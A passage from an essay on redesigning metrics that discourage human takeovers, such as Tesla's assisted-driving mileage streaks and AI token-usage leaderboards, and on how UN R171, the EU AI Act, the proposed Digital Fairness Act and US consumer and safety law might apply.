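Only the rule on prices and evaluations would meet outright opposition. Dropping the reset is the easiest change to agree on because Tesla could still encourage people to use the system.

### A trip summary instead of a mileage streak

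The streak tells the driver that a good trip is one without a takeover. A summary could appear in the phone app once the car has parked, and treat a justified takeover as a success. An invented example:

| Item | What the driver sees |
|---|---|
| Distance | 23 miles, 21 of them supervised |
| Takeover on Mill Road | You braked as the car pulled out near a cyclist. Good call. |
| Takeover at home | You chose a different parking space. |
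| Worth watching | The car drifted over the lane line at the station roundabout. It has done this there before. |
| Attention | One warning, answered in two seconds |

The summary has no streak, score or ranking, and it reports the parking takeover without praise or blame. The roundabout entry describes a mistake by the system that the driver let pass, which a mileage count would have recorded as success. This helps the driver learn where the system fails. However, the summary can include only mistakes that the car's software recognizes afterwards.

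Somebody has to decide which takeovers were justified. Tesla could combine its simulations of interventions with the driver's own explanation, but the simulations will sometimes be wrong. Let *e* be the share of needless takeovers that the summary wrongly praises, *b* the value of the praise to the driver, and *c* the effort of taking over. A needless takeover then earns *e × b* on average, so it isn't worth making as long as

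*b < c / e*

If a needless takeover takes 1 unit of effort and the summary wrongly praises one in ten of them, drivers have a reason to invent emergencies only when the praise is worth more than 10 units to them. A line of text is probably worth less than that, but a discount or a badge might be worth more.

A driver could still game the summary by waiting. If a driver brakes at the first sign of trouble, the simulation may show that the car would have corrected itself. A driver who waits another second has an obvious near miss and gets the praise, which would bring back the delay the redesign was meant to remove. To prevent this, reviewers should judge the situation as it looked when the problem first became visible, and the summary should praise an early takeover in a doubtful situation as readily as a late one.

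No design can stop drivers from thinking about something else while watching the road, or from keeping their own count of trips without a takeover and posting it.

### A team report instead of a token leaderboard

Companies have begun to replace token rankings. Conaway reports that Salesforce now counts "Agentic Work Units", which are meant to represent completed work, and that the data company Starburst judges its use of AI by how fast it delivers software and responds to incidents. Both are closer to results than token counts are, but neither measures how well people check the agent.

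A monthly report could put outcomes and review side by side for each team, and leave individuals out. Here are two invented teams of the same size:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Token cost | $18,000 | $6,000 |
| Changes merged | 400 | 260 |
| Changes reworked or reversed within 90 days | 60 | 13 |
| Cost per change that lasted | $53 | $24 |
| Changes reviewed by someone other than the author | 55% | 85% |
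| Planted bugs caught | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Sound changes wrongly rejected | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Team A would easily win a token leaderboard. It also completed more lasting changes, 340 against 247, so the report does not simply reverse the ranking. A manager should ask whether Team A has more code than it can review, and whether its extra changes are worth the money. With only 20 planted bugs per team, the gap in how many were caught could be due to chance, so the manager should wait for several months of results before acting on it.

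Teams have many ways to improve these numbers without improving their work. They can split one change into three, postpone a repair until day 91, or warn each other about a planted bug. A reviewer can write "looks good" on every change to make it count as reviewed. Rejecting everything to catch more planted bugs is harder to hide, because the last row would show it.

The row on reversals has a subtler flaw, which is that it can discourage intervention. If a high figure embarrasses the team, a developer who finds a bad change has a reason to leave it in place, just as a driver with a streak has a reason not to brake. The report could reduce this pressure by separating faults the team found from faults customers found, and treating only the second kind as failures. The company should also keep the report out of pay decisions, which would make every weakness in it worse.

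### Rules for assisted driving

The regulations on assisted driving, human oversight and consumer protection do not specifically address rewards for use. The EU's Digital Fairness Act comes closest, but it is still a proposal.

For cars in Europe, the main text is UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), known as R171, which sets conditions for approving Level 2 systems. It does not govern cars sold in the United States, where most reports of Tesla's streaks come from. R171 requires manufacturers to design the system to keep the driver engaged, avoid overreliance, and guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse. The driver must be able to override the system safely at any time.

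The introduction to UN Regulation No. 171 (R171) notes that drivers tend to supervise less as a system gets better, and that monitoring cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement". A regulator could argue that a streak count that resets when the driver takes over conflicts with the duty to avoid overreliance. The manufacturer could answer that the driver can still brake and is free to ignore the count. R171's general requirements do not mention scores or rewards, so the regulator would need evidence that the count changes drivers' behaviour.

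R171 also defines "driver override", which Tesla's release notes do not. The term covers any action to intervene temporarily using the brake, transmission, accelerator or steering.

Under the text's more specific rule on wording, manufacturers should not market a system with terms that national authorities have deemed misleading. In October 2026 Germany's transport ministry called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading, and Tesla now sells the system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Regulators can evidently change what a company tells drivers, and a streak is also a message to drivers about how to use the car.

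Manufacturers can ask for exemptions. R171 forbids the system from starting a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, while it is warning the driver about inattention. Tesla asked European authorities to waive this rule, arguing that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America followed such a warning within seven seconds, though that is still about 13 million lane changes.

The UN rules are also becoming more permissive. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed standards that allow features the earlier rules restricted. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) criticized this as risky. A further proposal from April (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) would let cars stop prompting drivers to keep their hands on the wheel on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. If drivers don't have to hold the wheel, safety depends more on whether they are watching and willing to step in.

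### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to override the system's output or stop the system, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A counter that discouraged people from stopping the system would work against these requirements, but Article 14 does not mention incentives.

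It also does not cover either of the main examples. The Act leaves cars largely to vehicle law, and writing ordinary business software is not on its list of high-risk uses. The list does include AI that employers use to evaluate workers, so the Act might cover an AI tool that turned token counts into performance ratings, but not a plain ranking by token count, which involves no AI. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for listed uses to as late as December 2027.

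### EU rules on manipulative design

A 2005 EU directive bans unfair commercial practices that distort consumers' economic decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act also bans manipulative interfaces, but only on online platforms. The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the 2005 directive. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposed ban on manipulative interfaces would cover any trader with an online interface. Tesla's phone app would presumably count as an online interface, and the screen in the car might.

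Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service counts as an economic decision under the proposal. That suits a complaint about a streak of days that keeps a subscriber paying, but it suits Chuck Cook's complaint less well, because deciding not to brake is hardly an economic decision.

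According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the proposal and a separate one for children, the KIDS Act, are the first EU texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that services would have to let users switch off features that encourage compulsive use, whether the company intended this or could have foreseen it. Москаль's article on a Russian business site, *Сова Duolingo больше не будет нервировать* ("Duolingo's owl will no longer get on your nerves"), says that these features include streaks. Digital-rights campaigners had asked for something similar. EDRi's *A fair digital future at risk* lists streaks that pressure people to return as an example of addictive design, and BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) called for companies to disable such features by default.

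If a streak is on by default, Tesla could comply with the law by offering an off switch and still leave the risk much as it was. The owners who care most about a streak are the least likely to switch it off, and they are the ones who might delay a takeover.

ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, rejects the whole category. It argues that no clinical evidence shows these features to be addictive, and that "excessive" use could equally describe reading or watching television. That is a serious objection to a law about compulsion, but the case against a mileage streak does not depend on addiction. Even a mild preference for keeping the streak would be enough to make drivers less willing to intervene.

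An enforcement reform that accompanies the proposal would allow fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (Benton, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, and companies would then have 12 months to comply. The proposal protects consumers in their dealings with businesses, so it would not cover an employer's leaderboard.

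### Consumer protection in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, and although the law does not mention streaks or scores, it is broad enough to cover them. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits do not outweigh the harm. Tesla could argue that drivers can avoid injury by ignoring the count and braking. The FTC would also have to show that injury was likely, which nobody has yet done. The agency has used its powers against dark patterns before. In 2022, for example, the games company Epic agreed to pay $245 million over designs that led players into unwanted purchases. But it is much easier to show that a button caused an unwanted purchase than that a number on a screen caused a driver to take over late.

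A deception case against a company would be simpler if it presented long streaks as proof that the car doesn't need supervision. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled that Tesla had marketed its driver assistance deceptively, but that case concerned product names.

NHTSA's power to seek a recall when a design creates an unreasonable safety risk may be more useful. Tesla's 2023 recall followed the agency's investigation of weak checks on drivers' attention. If a trial showed that the live count delayed takeovers, NHTSA could treat the count as part of the same kind of defect, and a software update could remove the display.
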